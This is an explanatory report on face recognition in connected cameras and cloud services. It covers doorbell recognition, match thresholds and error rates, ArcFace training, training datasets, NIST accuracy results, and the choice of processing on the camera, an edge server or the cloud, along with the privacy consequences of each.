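# Face recognition through connected cameras and cloud services: accuracy, privacy and surveillance

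## Terms, parts and uses of networked face recognition

Face recognition software compares faces to check whether two images show the same person or to find out who somebody is. Border posts run it on posed photographs. It also runs through the Internet of Things (IoT), the everyday devices that sense their surroundings and exchange data over a network, especially cameras in doorbells, in shops and over streets. Many of these cameras send images, or numbers computed from images, to a cloud back-end (remote servers, usually run by a company), where software compares each new face with faces already on file.

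### One visit to a front door

A video doorbell is a small example of the whole chain. *Familiar Faces*, a support page from Amazon's home camera company Ring, describes an optional feature that changes the alert "Person at Front Door" to "Chris at Front Door".

As Chris walks up the path, his face becomes large and clear enough to recognise between 9 and 13 feet from a recent Ring camera, or about 6 feet from an older one. Software finds the face in the picture. The recognition takes place on Ring's servers. Ring (2025) told the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, that the processing happens "in the cloud, not on the device". A neural network turns the face into a template, a list of numbers used to compare it with other faces. The software then compares Chris's template with the gallery, the stored templates of people this household's cameras have recorded before. Ring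 limits the gallery to 50 profiles. If a stored template is similar enough to Chris's, the name attached to it goes to the owner's phone.

Ring's page describes this from the customer's side. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) describes the engineering steps for such systems in general. The system captures an image with a camera, detects and aligns the face, creates a template, compares templates, and computes a similarity score. It declares a match if the score is at or above a set threshold. Grother tests face recognition algorithms at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs open benchmarks for developers from around the world.

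When a visitor's face is too far off, badly lit or turned away, the owner gets only a "Person" alert. When the face is clear enough but resembles nobody on file, the owner gets the alert "New Face at Front Door" and the system adds an unnamed entry to the library. The system can therefore store a template of a courier who has never heard of the feature. Such a courier is a bystander, meaning someone whose face the system processes although they neither own the device nor agreed to use it.

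### Who controls which part

The householder owns the camera and decides whether to switch recognition on. A home hub or a nearby server, called an edge server, may sit between the camera and the cloud. According to *StickFigure* (2026), a paper on cameras that output body poses instead of video, most video-based systems for sensing activity send raw footage to a home hub, an edge server or the cloud, or store it there. Whoever installed the hub tends to control it. The cloud back-end belongs to the manufacturer or to a company it hires. Manufacturers choose how to divide the system among these parts. Newer Google Nest cameras, for example, store face data on the device, as Android Authority reported.

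The user and the company share control of the gallery unequally. On a Ring system, only the account owner can name, merge or delete faces, while Ring stores and encrypts the profiles and decides when they expire. Grother describes the threshold as something the system owner sets to carry out a policy. Ring's page lists switches for the feature, for each camera and for each person's alerts, but no setting for how similar two faces must be to match. The company presumably sets that threshold, though the householder acts on the result.

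ISO/IEC (2022), the international standard vocabulary for biometrics, distinguishes the roles involved in running a biometric system. The system owner is accountable for the system overall, while the operator carries out the day-to-day procedures. A data controller determines why and how data are processed, and a data processor processes them on the controller's behalf. In a police operation, one organisation can hold several of these roles. The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, compares live images with its own list and is the data controller. With a Ring doorbell, the householder decides whom to name, while Ring decides how the comparison works and where the data are stored.

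### What the software is being used for

People use "face recognition" for several tasks that differ a good deal in what they require and what they reveal.

Face detection only finds faces in a picture. A phone's camera app does it to focus on the people in the frame, and needs no gallery. (Face analysis, such as estimating someone's age, also needs no gallery. It concerns what a face is like, not whose it is.)

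Verification, or 1:1 comparison, checks whether a person is who they claim to be. When someone tries to unlock a phone with their face, the software compares the face with the owner's stored template. Banks and other services can similarly compare a selfie with the photograph on an identity card.

Identification, or 1:N search, needs no claim. The software compares one face with a gallery of N people, as it did with Chris. Grother distinguishes two ways of using the result. In an investigation, such as a detective's search with a still from a shop camera, the system returns the most similar gallery entries, perhaps eight, and a person looks through them. In what he calls "lights out" use, such as an automatic boarding gate, the system returns only entries above a threshold and treats the result as correct with nobody checking. Because of this difference, ISO/IEC do not count a returned list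 of candidates as an identification decision, which somebody still has to make.

Watchlist alerting runs identification on everyone who passes, using a gallery of people the operator wants to be alerted to. Nearly every search should find no match. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) records a six-hour session on Ilford High Street on 6 January, with a watchlist of 16,843 people, an estimated 18,285 faces seen and 12 alerts. The force confirmed all 12 as true and made seven arrests. This is live face recognition, since the comparison happens as people walk by. Searching a recording afterwards uses much the same software, but by then it is too late to stop a person on the spot.

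Grouping puts together images that seem to show the same person without identifying that person. Ring's "New Faces" tab does this for home cameras. The European Commission's *Biometrics*, a page of worked examples for the European Union's AI Act, describes a police use, in which investigators sort crime-scene footage to see which faces recur before they compare anything with an outside database. Grouping is a more modest task than identification as long as the groups stay unnamed. On a Ring system, the owner only has to open an entry and type a name for the system to identify that person on the next visit.

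### The phone in the hand and the camera over the street

Unlocking a phone and scanning a crowd can rest on similar mathematics. Almost everything around the mathematics differs.

Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology* describes face recognition on a phone. The owner enrols their own face, then holds the phone within arm's length and glances at it. The phone compares that face with the owner's stored data, which never leaves the device, and requires a passcode after five failed attempts. The user chose the system, wants it to work and loses a few seconds if it fails.

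A person under a street camera has usually not claimed an identity or chosen to enroll. The software compares the person's face with every entry in a gallery that somebody else compiled. If the result is wrong, a guard or an officer may stop the passer-by.

ISO/IEC's standard vocabulary calls a subject cooperative if they want the capture to succeed, indifferent if they do not care, and uncooperative if they want it to fail. An uncooperative subject must know that the capture is taking place, and many people on camera do not. NIST's testers use "non-cooperative" for the broad case in which people do nothing to help and may never face the camera.

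Cooperation affects accuracy as well as consent. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) gives miss rates for the best algorithm of 2024 on several sets of video. When people passed a single webcam at a self-boarding gate, the algorithm missed almost none of them, against a gallery of 48,000 and with a threshold strict enough to allow only one false positive. In journalists' footage of celebrities it missed 20 percent, even though a gallery of only 935 people and an allowance of 100 false positives should have made the search easier. Hom, Grother and Ngan attribute the higher miss rate to heads turned well away from the lens and to enrolment pictures that were just as unposed.

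European law makes roughly the same distinction. The AI Act's test for "remote" identification is whether a system identifies people "without their active involvement". *Recital 17* excludes phone unlocking and similar checks because they are likely to have only a minor effect on fundamental rights. The distinction is harder to apply in some cases. In the European Commission's examples, stadium cameras in the walls and ceilings that help to identify offenders after an incident are remote, but a camera at the entrance that looks for banned fans is not, because each visitor has to step in front of it. Yet a banned fan has agreed to nothing and would much prefer not to be recognized. Stepping in front of a camera involves little cooperation, about as much as a visitor gives a video doorbell.

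### Scores, thresholds and the two ways of being wrong

The image that enters a comparison is the probe. If the gallery holds an entry for the same person, that entry is the probe's mate. The word is easy to confuse with "match", and the difference between them is what makes it possible to measure errors at all. Whether two images are mated is a fact about the people in them, which a tester knows from some other source. A match is the system's verdict. (Usage of "template" also varies a little: ISO/IEC reserve it for numbers stored for reference, while engineers commonly apply it to the probe's numbers too.)

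Verdict and fact can disagree in two directions, and each kind of error has one rate for 1:1 comparison and another for 1:N search. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) defines them by how testers count, with T for the threshold:

- False match rate (FMR): take many pairs of images of different people. The FMR is the share that score at or above T.
- False non-match rate (FNMR): take many pairs of images of the same person. The FNMR is the share that score below T.
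- False positive identification rate (FPIR): search for many people who are not in the gallery. The FPIR is the share of searches that return anyone at all at or above T.
- False negative identification rate (FNIR), or miss rate: search for many people who are in the gallery. The FNIR is the share of searches that fail to return the mate at or above T.

Moving the threshold exchanges one kind of error for the other. The scores below are invented for ten visitors to a building, five enrolled in its gallery and five strangers. An enrolled visitor's score is from the comparison with their own image in the gallery, and a stranger's is their highest score against anyone in the gallery.

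| Visitor | Score | T = 1.5 | T = 2.5 | T = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolled: Ana | 4.5 | found | found | found |
| Enrolled: Ben | 3.9 | found | found | found |
| Enrolled: Cleo | 3.4 | found | found | missed |
| Enrolled: Dev | 2.8 | found | found | missed |
| Enrolled: Eva | 1.7 | found | missed | missed |
| Stranger 1 | 3.1 | false alarm | false alarm | no alert |
| Stranger 2 | 2.3 | false alarm | no alert | no alert |
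| Stranger 3 | 1.6 | false alarm | no alert | no alert |
| Stranger 4 | 0.9 | no alert | no alert | no alert |
| Stranger 5 | 0.4 | no alert | no alert | no alert |
| FNIR | | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| FPIR | | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

No threshold classifies Stranger 1, Dev and Eva all correctly, because Stranger 1 resembles somebody in the gallery more closely than Dev or Eva resembles their own enrolment picture. A better algorithm or camera might separate the strangers' scores from those of the enrolled people.

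The right threshold depends on which error does more harm. NIST recommends a threshold above zero for automated uses such as aircraft boarding, where false positives must be rare and staff seldom step in. Police who review candidates after a crime don't need one, because a person checks every entry on the list. Someone the system fails to recognize at a locked door can try again, but a false positive at a sports arena can lead security staff to throw out the wrong person.

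Similarity scores are easy to misread because they are not probabilities and each developer picks its own scale. The threshold of 0.64 used in the Ilford session does not mean that the system was 64 percent sure. Grother compared two photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, with several algorithms. An algorithm from 2025 gave a score of 0.4118, a strong match on its scale, while one from 2014 gave a higher score of 0.562 that did not count as a match on its own scale.

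Nor can a false match rate for 1:1 comparison simply carry over to a search. A stranger who tries to unlock a phone has one chance to resemble the wrong person, and a stranger in front of a watchlist has as many chances as there are entries. If the comparisons were independent of one another, the relation would be

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

which is close to N × FMR while that product is small. Apple puts the chance that a random person could unlock someone else's phone below one in a million. Suppose a street system worked at exactly one in a million. Against Ring's 50 profiles it would give a false alarm for about one stranger in 20,000. Against the 16,843 people on the Ilford watchlist the figure would be about one in 60, or some 300 false alarms among the faces that passed that day. Real comparisons are not independent (siblings exist), so this is only a rough guide. Still, the Metropolitan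 Police recorded no false alerts in that session, and so the system must have been working at a far stricter rate than the one Apple advertises.

The police log can't record misses because nobody knows how many people on the list walked down the street without setting off an alert. Miss rates come from tests in which the experimenter knows who is enrolled. Even in these tests, video complicates the count, because a tracker may lose a woman as she crosses the frame and pick her up again, producing three searches for one person. Hom and colleagues therefore count people rather than searches. They score her as found if any of the three searches returns her at or above the threshold, and they count someone who isn't enrolled as at most one false positive, however many searches go wrong.

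Somebody standing in front of one of these cameras would want to know how often the system errs, whether it errs more often for people like them, who holds the data, and what else the system can be used for. NIST points out that one fixed threshold can produce different error rates for different groups. The gallery that lets a doorbell announce Chris, for example, also lets the doorbell's owner filter the stored recordings for every video in which the software has recognised him.

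## How a neural network turns a face into an identity

When Chris walks up to the door, the camera captures a video frame made up of millions of numbers that record the colour of each pixel. Most of those pixels show the porch and hedge. Recognition software reduces the numbers in stages to a yes or no answer. Companies mostly keep their networks secret, but researchers have published enough working systems to show what happens at each stage.

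### From a video frame to a template

The first step is detection, in which a neural network takes the whole frame and returns a rectangle around each face it finds. *Biometric Sample Quality* (Busch, 2026) describes this step in OFIQ, open-source software that grades face photographs and needs much the same preparation as recognition. OFIQ keeps only the largest face, while a street system has to process every face it detects. If the detector misses a face, the system doesn't produce a template or score for it.

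Software can also reject poor pictures at this point. *State of the Art in Biometrics*, a NIST tutorial by Grother, Ngan and Watson, shows that a quality check leaves the system with no usable picture of some people but reduces false non-matches, or failures to match two pictures of the same person, among the rest.

Alignment turns the rectangle into a small square in which the eyes, nose and mouth are always in about the same place. A second network locates landmarks on the face. OFIQ finds 98 of them, which is its slowest step, and rotates the picture until the eyes are level. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018), the paper behind one of the most widely used training methods, uses five landmarks and a square of 112 by 112 pixels. Alignment corrects a tilted head quite well, but it can't recover the far side of a face that has turned away.

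The square then enters the network that does the recognition proper. With three colour values for each pixel it holds 37,632 numbers, and the network turns them into 512, the template. The early layers respond to edges and patches of shading, and later layers combine these into larger patterns. None of the 512 numbers need correspond to anything as simple as the width of a nose. Deng and colleagues' larger network took about 15 milliseconds per face. For video, they simply averaged the templates from all the frames. (A template may look like gibberish, but software can reconstruct a recognisable face from one.)

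### From two templates to a decision

It helps to picture a template as an arrow in a space of 512 dimensions. The software scales every arrow to length 1, so that only its direction counts, and measures how similar two templates a and b are by the cosine of the angle θ between them:

cos θ = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a₅₁₂b₅₁₂

The comparison stage takes two templates and returns one number, which is 1 if their arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In a search, the software can repeat this calculation for every gallery entry and sort the results. A gallery of 12 million people requires about six billion multiplications, which is not much for a modern graphics processor. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* notes that some search algorithms do not simply make N separate comparisons, one for each gallery entry.

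The sum is meaningful only if the same network produced both templates. As Grother et al. point out, there is no standard for face templates, and each developer's network arranges its roughly 512 dimensions in its own way. An operator who switches to a better algorithm has to recompute the whole gallery from the original photographs. So even a company that needs only templates for its daily work has a reason to keep the photographs.

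The last stage compares the score with the threshold. If a tester plots the scores of many same-person pairs and many different-person pairs, they form two humps. Where the humps overlap, any threshold will wrongly match some different-person pairs, miss some same-person pairs, or both. The network is trained to move the two humps apart.

### Training with an angular margin

Before training, the network's settings are random and its templates point in no useful direction. The ArcFace method gives each person in the training set a direction of their own, called a centre, which is also a list of 512 numbers. The program measures the angle between each training image's template and every centre. It then computes a penalty, called the loss, and slightly adjusts the network and the centres to reduce it. In their main training run, Deng and colleagues did this 180,000 times with 512 images at a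 time. Their collection held 5.8 million images, so the network processed each one about sixteen times.

For a single image the loss is

L = −ln [ e^(s·cos(θ + m)) / ( e^(s·cos(θ + m)) + Σ e^(s·cos θⱼ) ) ]

Here θ is the angle between the image and the centre of the person it shows, θⱼ is the angle between the image and the centre of another person j, and the sum is over all the other people. The fraction behaves like the probability that the network assigns to the right person, so the loss is close to 0 when the fraction is close to 1.

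The scale s, which Deng and colleagues set to 64, is needed because cosines only range from −1 to 1, which is too narrow to single out one person among tens of thousands. Without scaling, in a training set of 85,000 people, an image exactly on its own centre and at right angles to all the other centres would still have a loss above 10.

The method's distinguishing feature is the margin m, an extra angle of 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) that the program adds to θ during training. Even with this added angle, the image must count as closest to its own centre.

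Suppose an image has a cosine of 0.80 to the centre of its true identity and 0.45 to the centre of one rival, with all other identities too far away to affect the loss. The corresponding angles are 36.9 and 63.3 degrees, so the image is already much closer to the right centre. The table gives its loss without the margin, with the margin, and after further training has brought the image to within 30 degrees of its centre.

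| Case | Angle to own centre, as counted | Cosine | Cosine × 64 | Rival's cosine × 64 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 36.9° | 0.80 | 51.2 | 28.8 | about 0.0000000002 |
| Margin of 0.5 | 65.5° | 0.41 | 26.5 | 28.8 | about 2.4 |
| Margin of 0.5, image now at 30° | 58.6° | 0.52 | 33.3 | 28.8 | about 0.01 |

Without the margin, the loss is practically zero, so training barely moves the image any further. With the margin, the same image is treated as farther from its own centre than from the rival's, and the loss jumps to 2.4. Shifting the template by only seven degrees removes most of that loss. The same process applies to every image of a person, so the images end up tightly bundled around one centre, with a gap between that bundle and the next. In Deng and colleagues' runs, the angle between an image and its own centre fell from about 90 degrees to about 30.

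A margin can take other forms, though its exact form seems to matter much less than having one. SphereFace, an earlier method, multiplies the angle, and CosFace subtracts a constant from the cosine. Deng and colleagues trained both and ArcFace on the same half a million images and tested them on AgeDB-30, a set of photographs of people at different ages. ArcFace got 95.15 percent of pairs right, CosFace 94.56 and SphereFace 91.70. On LFW, an older and easier benchmark, ArcFace led CosFace by 0.02 percentage points.

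### Before and after ArcFace

Facebook's DeepFace showed in 2014 how well a deep network could verify faces. Its developers trained it as a classifier that had to name the person in each picture. Google's FaceNet, in 2015, instead trained on triplets, each made up of two pictures of one person and one of somebody else. The loss required the two matching pictures to be closer together than the mismatched pair by a set margin. This directly trains the comparison a face system needs, but the number of possible triplets grows very quickly with the collection, and picking the useful ones is hard. ArcFace, which appeared at a conference in 2019 after circulating for a year, combines the two approaches. It trains as a classifier with a margin, but measures that margin from a single centre for each person. In Deng and colleagues' comparison, this worked better than a margin within triplets.

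A fixed margin has a weakness, though. It has the most effect on the images farthest from their centres, and not all of these are useful for training. Some show a turned head or an unusual expression, which the network should learn to handle. Others are too blurred to identify, and the network can reduce its loss on them only by using something irrelevant, such as clothing. Two later methods, MagFace (2021) and AdaFace (2022), distinguish these cases by the length of the arrow before scaling, which ArcFace discards. MagFace trains the network to produce long arrows for clear images and applies a larger margin to them. AdaFace treats the length as a sign of image quality and gives difficult images more weight if they are sharp and less if they are not.

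The length of a face's feature vector can also indicate the quality of the photograph. OFIQ uses a MagFace network to give each photograph an overall quality score, and Busch's four sample pictures score between 7 and 84. A camera could use this score to ask for another picture before any comparison.

Newer designs use more than the face. Liguori (2026), in *Session 1 — Benchmarking and Evaluation*, summarises a talk by Xiaoming Liu of the University of North Carolina, whose work includes recognising people from far away. SapiensID, presented in 2025, is a single model for face and body. It divides a picture into patches that are fine over the face, coarser over the torso and coarsest elsewhere. The number of patches varies from picture to picture, and training hides some of them at random so that the model learns to work with whatever patches are available. FusionAgent (2026) belongs to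 a line of work that combines the results of separate models for face, body and gait. These designs matter little for a doorbell camera six feet from a visitor, but more for a camera on a mast, where the face may be only a few pixels wide.

### Why it works on people outside the training set

A front-door system has to recognise Chris, who is almost certainly not one of the 85,000 people the network was trained on. Deng and colleagues therefore delete the centres for those 85,000 people, some 43 million numbers, once training is over. The rest of the network can turn any face into a template, so the system enrols Chris by computing and storing his template, without any retraining.

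The network can also separate the templates of people who were not in its training set. That set shows each person in varying light, at various angles and often at different ages, so the network can keep the loss low only by responding to features that differ between people but persist across photographs of the same person. Those features also vary among people outside the training set. The margin helps too, because it forces more separation than the training set alone requires. Deng and colleagues found that ordinary classification could tell apart the people in the training set but was "not discriminative enough" for new ones, and *Towards Fair Face Verification* (2023) likewise credits ArcFace's tight grouping of each person's templates with helping it generalise to unseen identities.

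The test results bear this out. Deng and colleagues removed everyone who appeared in both the training and the test data. A network trained on about 10,000 people still judged 99.53 percent of the LFW pairs correctly. (A benchmark of a few thousand pairs can't say whether the false match rate is one in a million, which is why NIST's far larger tests carry more weight.)

No theorem guarantees that this carries over to everyone. If the training data includes few people of a certain age or origin, the network gets little training in telling them apart. NIST lists such under-representation as one possible cause of higher false match rates in some groups.

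### Where the training faces came from

Public collections of faces mostly came from the web. These are the ones Deng and colleagues list for training:

| Collection | People | Images |
|---|---|---|
| CASIA | 10,000 | 0.5 million |
| VGGFace2 | 9,100 | 3.3 million |
| MS1MV2 | 85,000 | 5.8 million |
| MS1M-DeepGlint | 87,000 | 3.9 million |
| Asian-DeepGlint | 94,000 | 2.83 million |

MS1MV2 is a cleaned-up version of MS-Celeb-1M, which Microsoft assembled from web pictures of celebrities and other people with a public presence, without asking them. Microsoft withdrew the original in 2019, but by then copies and derived versions were in wide use. Cleaning mattered because web searches return many pictures of the wrong person, and a mislabelled picture pulls a template towards somebody else's centre. Deng and colleagues cleaned the dataset semi-automatically and hired annotators of the same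 ethnicity as the people pictured for the doubtful cases, reasoning that people judge unfamiliar kinds of faces badly.

The data that commercial developers train on is largely unknown. Grother and colleagues describe the template-making networks as trade secrets, and NIST tests them as black boxes, measuring the output of the programs developers submit.

One way around the consent problem is to train on images of invented people, which generative models can produce in many poses and styles. According to Liguori's summary, a good synthetic set needs many subjects, varied styles and control over identity, so that each invented person stays the same from picture to picture. The summary reports results roughly equal to those from real faces but gives no figures. The image generators generally learned from photographs of real people, so the method reduces but does not end the dependence on such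 photographs.

### Accuracy when conditions are good

Error rates have fallen sharply. Grother and colleagues follow one American developer, Rank One Computing, through its submissions to NIST. At a false match rate of one in a million, its software rejected 28 percent of same-person pairs in 2017 and less than 0.2 percent by 2023. In searches of 1.6 million people, with false positives held to 1 percent, its miss rate fell from 31 percent in 2018 to below 0.3 percent in 2023. An operator running a system bought in 2017 may therefore have a very different product from the one in today's rankings, and Grother lists old algorithms as a risk.

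In June 2026 Grother examined whether face recognition is a solved problem, using photographs of himself. He enrolled a 2004 portrait in a gallery with 12 million other people, then searched the gallery with ten algorithms, using pictures from other years. The searches ranked the portrait first, with a high score, for a photograph half in shadow from 2003, one from 2007 with the head pitched by 55 degrees, a full profile from 2014 and a driving licence from 2021. Results were worse for three other pictures. For one, the portrait came first but with a weak score. For another, it appeared in 15th place with a single algorithm, and for the third it was not in the top 50.

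This is an impressive demonstration, but it concerns one adult man who picked the pictures. ROC (2024), formerly Rank One, reports that on the hardest part, matching frontal pictures to profiles, several good algorithms ranked the right person first about 95 percent of the time in a database of 1.6 million. Ranking first is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because every such search ranks someone first. When NIST staff searched 12 million mugshots with a photograph of Mei Ngan's sister, ten algorithms ranked Ngan, who was in the gallery, first, but with weak scores that a sensible threshold would have rejected.

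Grother's own answer to the question is that a face search will succeed 100 percent of the time if several conditions hold together:

- The algorithm is recent and among the leaders.
- The gallery contains a mate.
- The mate is no more than X years old.
- Nobody has manipulated the image.
- The image has only limited quality problems.

He adds caveats about twins, covered faces, deliberate attacks, demographic groups and the details of the application. Identical twins alone are about 0.7 percent of people in the United States.

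Grother gives no value for X, and no single value would work, because a child's portrait goes out of date far sooner than a forty-year-old's. The quality condition refers to what he calls the capture envelope, which in his illustration allows the head to turn or nod by 5 degrees and tilt by 8. Searches within the envelope should succeed, but his own also succeeded well outside it. Street cameras routinely fail to meet the second condition, because few passers-by are on their watchlists.

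Vendors often announce their search results as rankings. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French supplier, reported in August that it had come first in all of NIST's mugshot searches, including the one with 12 million people. It also reported cutting its errors in matching visa and border photographs by more than 40 percent compared with its 2025 entry. The announcement gives no error rates, but in earlier NIST tests the leading algorithms missed between one and two people in a thousand. IDEMIA found the right person in 99.88 percent of searches in the 12-million mugshot test of February 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. ID Tech's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives a miss rate of 0.15 percent for the Japanese company NEC, with one false positive per thousand searches for people not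 enrolled.

For 1:1 comparison, current figures are available. Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification*, a vendor's summary of NIST's results as they stood on 19 October 2026, covers a table with one algorithm from each of 451 developers. It gives these false non-match rates:

| Pictures compared | False match rate allowed | Best | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
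| Two mugshots, 12 or more years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.61% |
| Visa photo and border photo | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| Visa and border photos, heads turned 45° or more apart | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Two border photos | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border photo and kiosk photo | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

Twelve years of ageing in adults makes no visible difference to the best algorithms, and a turned head makes little. The median error rate is two to six times the best rate on good photographs, but nearly seventeen times the best rate on two webcam pictures from a border desk. A buyer who knows only that a camera "has face recognition" can't tell which column of this table applies.

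In the last row, even the best algorithm rejects one genuine pair in thirty, although the travellers at the kiosks cooperated and the permitted false match rate is ten times higher than in the other border tests. No officer was there to aim the camera, so many faces point downwards and some lie partly outside the frame.

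## Dividing the work between camera, local server and cloud

Detection, alignment, template-making and comparison can run on different machines. A designer can split the work after any of these steps and send the result over the network. Where the split falls determines how much data travels, how long the answer takes and who could see the face along the way.

### Four places to cut the chain

The simplest camera uploads its video to the cloud for analysis. It can be cheap and old, since it only has to compress the picture and send it. The company's servers receive everything in view, including the neighbour's front door and people whose faces the software never detects. Encryption prevents the internet provider from seeing the video, but the server has to decrypt it for analysis. The company can therefore view the video, and so can an intruder on its servers or a police force with a valid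 order. Upkeep is easy because the company installs a better recognition model on its own servers and every customer has it that day.

A camera with a little more computing power can detect faces itself and upload only a small crop around each one. The rest of the scene, such as a neighbour's door, is not uploaded. The company still receives a recognisable photograph of everyone who comes close enough, and it can still update the recognition network on its own servers. But if the camera misses a face, the server has no chance to find it because it never receives the full frame.

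If the camera also runs the recognition network, it can send a template instead of a picture. Software can reconstruct a likeness from an unprotected template, so engineers may encrypt or transform the template before sending it. The company still learns who came to which door and when. This design is the hardest to maintain because templates from different networks are not comparable, so every camera has to run the network that produced the gallery. A company with three generations of camera in people's homes must either keep three galleries or limit every camera to a network the oldest can run.

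In an all-local system, the gallery and the comparison sit on the camera or on a hub in the same building. No face data has to leave the building, and recognition continues when the internet connection fails. Whoever runs the device can see the data, and so can anyone who steals it if the storage is not encrypted. Brogan, Yohe and Cornett (2025), in *CHAMP*, describe a portable version from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. Operators plug modules for face detection, face recognition or gait into a small computer, and an encrypted gallery sits on a removable drive. Upkeep grows with the number of sites. An operator who wants the same watchlist on fifty street cameras has to store a copy on each one and update all fifty when someone is removed from the list.

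### What the cut saves in bandwidth

A camera that streams at 4 megabits per second sends about 43 gigabytes a day. The table compares this with other data the camera might send if 200 faces pass it in a day.

| What leaves the camera | Size of each | Total per day |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous video | 0.5 MB per second | 43.2 GB |
| 200 video clips of 30 seconds | 15 MB | 3 GB |
| 200 face crops | 5 KB | 1 MB |
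| 200 templates of 512 four-byte numbers | 2 KB | 0.4 MB |
| 200 text alerts | 0.1 KB | 0.02 MB |

Detecting faces on the camera reduces the traffic about 43,000-fold, while computing the templates there as well reduces it only another 2.5-fold. In the Ilford session, on a busy street, the 18,285 faces would take up 91 MB as cropped images and 37 MB as templates, at one picture per person. A single camera's video over the same six hours would take up 10.8 GB.

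Templates lose even their small size advantage if the face crops are well compressed. Hurtik and Sochor (2026), in *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression*, compressed face crops to 1,024 bytes, half the size of the template in the table. They work for Innovatrics, a face recognition company, and wanted photographs small enough for the barcode on an identity document. With the common WebP format, an ArcFace network could still verify posed portraits with an equal error rate (the rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally frequent) of 0.09 percent. At 512 bytes, the choice of format made a large difference. With the false match rate held to one in 10,000, the software rejected between 28 and 98 percent of genuine pairs when the images were compressed with JPEG and several newer formats. With WebP it rejected 6 percent, but on less controlled photographs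 it rejected 24.3 percent, compared with 6.9 percent for the company's own format. Bandwidth alone is therefore a poor reason to choose templates over crops, and a better one is to keep the photograph off the server.

Chronis, Papadopoulos and Varlamis (2026), in *Sustainable Face Recognition on Low-Power Devices with VQ-VAE Embeddings*, tried splitting the work after the face is cropped but before its template is computed. Their device turns the face into a string of codes, each pointing to one of 256 entries in a codebook it shares with the server. The server rebuilds the picture from the codes and computes a template from it. They estimate the message at 128 bytes, which looks too low. They use the length of a codebook entry as the number of codes, but these are different quantities. The rebuilt pictures are also only about as faithful as those Hurtik and Sochor's format produces from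 a kilobyte.

The server ends up with a face image good enough to recognise people by, although the paper presents the design as private because no raw image leaves the device. The system was also less accurate than the same recognition network working from the original pictures, making the right decision on 72 percent of access requests compared with 81 percent. Half the requests came from authorised people. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small hobbyist computer, the encoder took 8 milliseconds and the full recognition network took 70, so a device of that class could have computed the template itself without a noticeable wait at the door. The encoder's main advantage is its size, 0.23 MB compared with 107 MB for the full network.

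### Delay and energy

Early papers seldom measured the whole system. *Deep learning-based intelligent face recognition in IoT-cloud environment* (Masud, Muhammad and colleagues, 2020) proposed a tree-like network meant to need less computation, and reported accuracies of 98.65, 99.19 and 95.84 percent on three collections of photographs. The last figure is for LFW, on which ArcFace had already passed 99 percent. None of the three figures measures the camera, the connection or energy use, which distinguish an IoT system from face recognition on a desktop computer.

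For *Deployment of Facial Recognition Models at the Edge*, Zhou and Keoh (2020) built a door-access system in two versions, one on a Raspberry Pi with a plug-in accelerator and one in the cloud, and had twelve people try each version ten times. The local version answered in 0.036 seconds and the cloud version in 2.891. Someone walking at an ordinary pace covers about four metres while the cloud version responds, which matters little at a front door but more if an officer is waiting to stop a passer-by. Part of the gap was due to slower processing in the cloud, where the server took 0.418 seconds over a calculation that the accelerator finished in a tenth of that time. However, more than two seconds of the delay came from outside the recognition step, mostly from the network connection. Accuracy was similar, at 64 percent locally and 62 percent in the cloud. Both figures were down from 93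 percent on stored photographs, a drop that Zhou and Keoh attribute to the camera and the lighting.

In *Cloud versus Edge Deployment Strategies of Real-Time Face Recognition Inference*, Koubaa, Ammar and colleagues (2021) ran 294 experiments on cloud graphics processors and on Jetson boards, which are small computers with a built-in graphics processor. The software that made recognition fastest also raised energy use, by up to 40 percent on the boards. Their benchmark ranks hardware and software by speed, memory and energy, but not by recognition accuracy.

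Energy use can decide where a battery-powered camera's images are processed. Lee, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Is Low Power Enough?*, measured each stage on a wireless camera that photographs a scene, detects an object and transmits the crop over LoRa, a slow long-range radio. The detector was for general objects, but the steps are the same for faces. On a recent chip with a built-in neural accelerator, detection used 160 millijoules and the radio 692, out of a total of 1,066. On an older type of chip with no accelerator, detection used more than the radio, 639 millijoules compared with 292, and the whole cycle took 25 seconds instead of 2.5. At 100 pictures a day, four AA cells would last a projected 381 days with the faster chip and 89 with the slower one. Sending the uncompressed photograph over the same radio would take half an hour.

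Home cameras mostly use Wi-Fi, which is far faster, so the exact ratio won't apply to them. Continuous recognition also uses much more energy than handling 100 pictures a day. The modules in Brogan and colleagues' portable system typically draw 5 to 10 watts each, and at that rate one would drain the same four cells in under three hours.

### TriCloudEdge, a system in three tiers

Designers can also combine these arrangements, handling easy cases nearby and passing the rest on. Violettas and Mamatas (2026), in *TriCloudEdge*, built such a system from very cheap parts. It works as follows:

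1. A camera board that costs less than €10 runs face detection on a picture, which takes about 4.45 seconds.
2. The board sends the face to a second, slightly dearer board that serves as the local server. It sends pieces of 1 KB, to keep its small memory from overflowing. This transfer takes 8.2 seconds on average with one communication protocol and 11.1 with another.
3. The local server compares the face with its own gallery in about 1.09 seconds. In the published log that gallery has four entries.
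4. If the server recognises the face, it can return the result to the camera at once. Otherwise it uploads the picture to Amazon's cloud, where the company's Rekognition service compares it with a gallery of famous people.
5. The cloud's result travels back through the local server to the camera, which can then trigger something. In the demonstration, Rekognition returns the name Bill Gates and the camera's log reads "Bill is at the gate, OPEN THE DOOR!"

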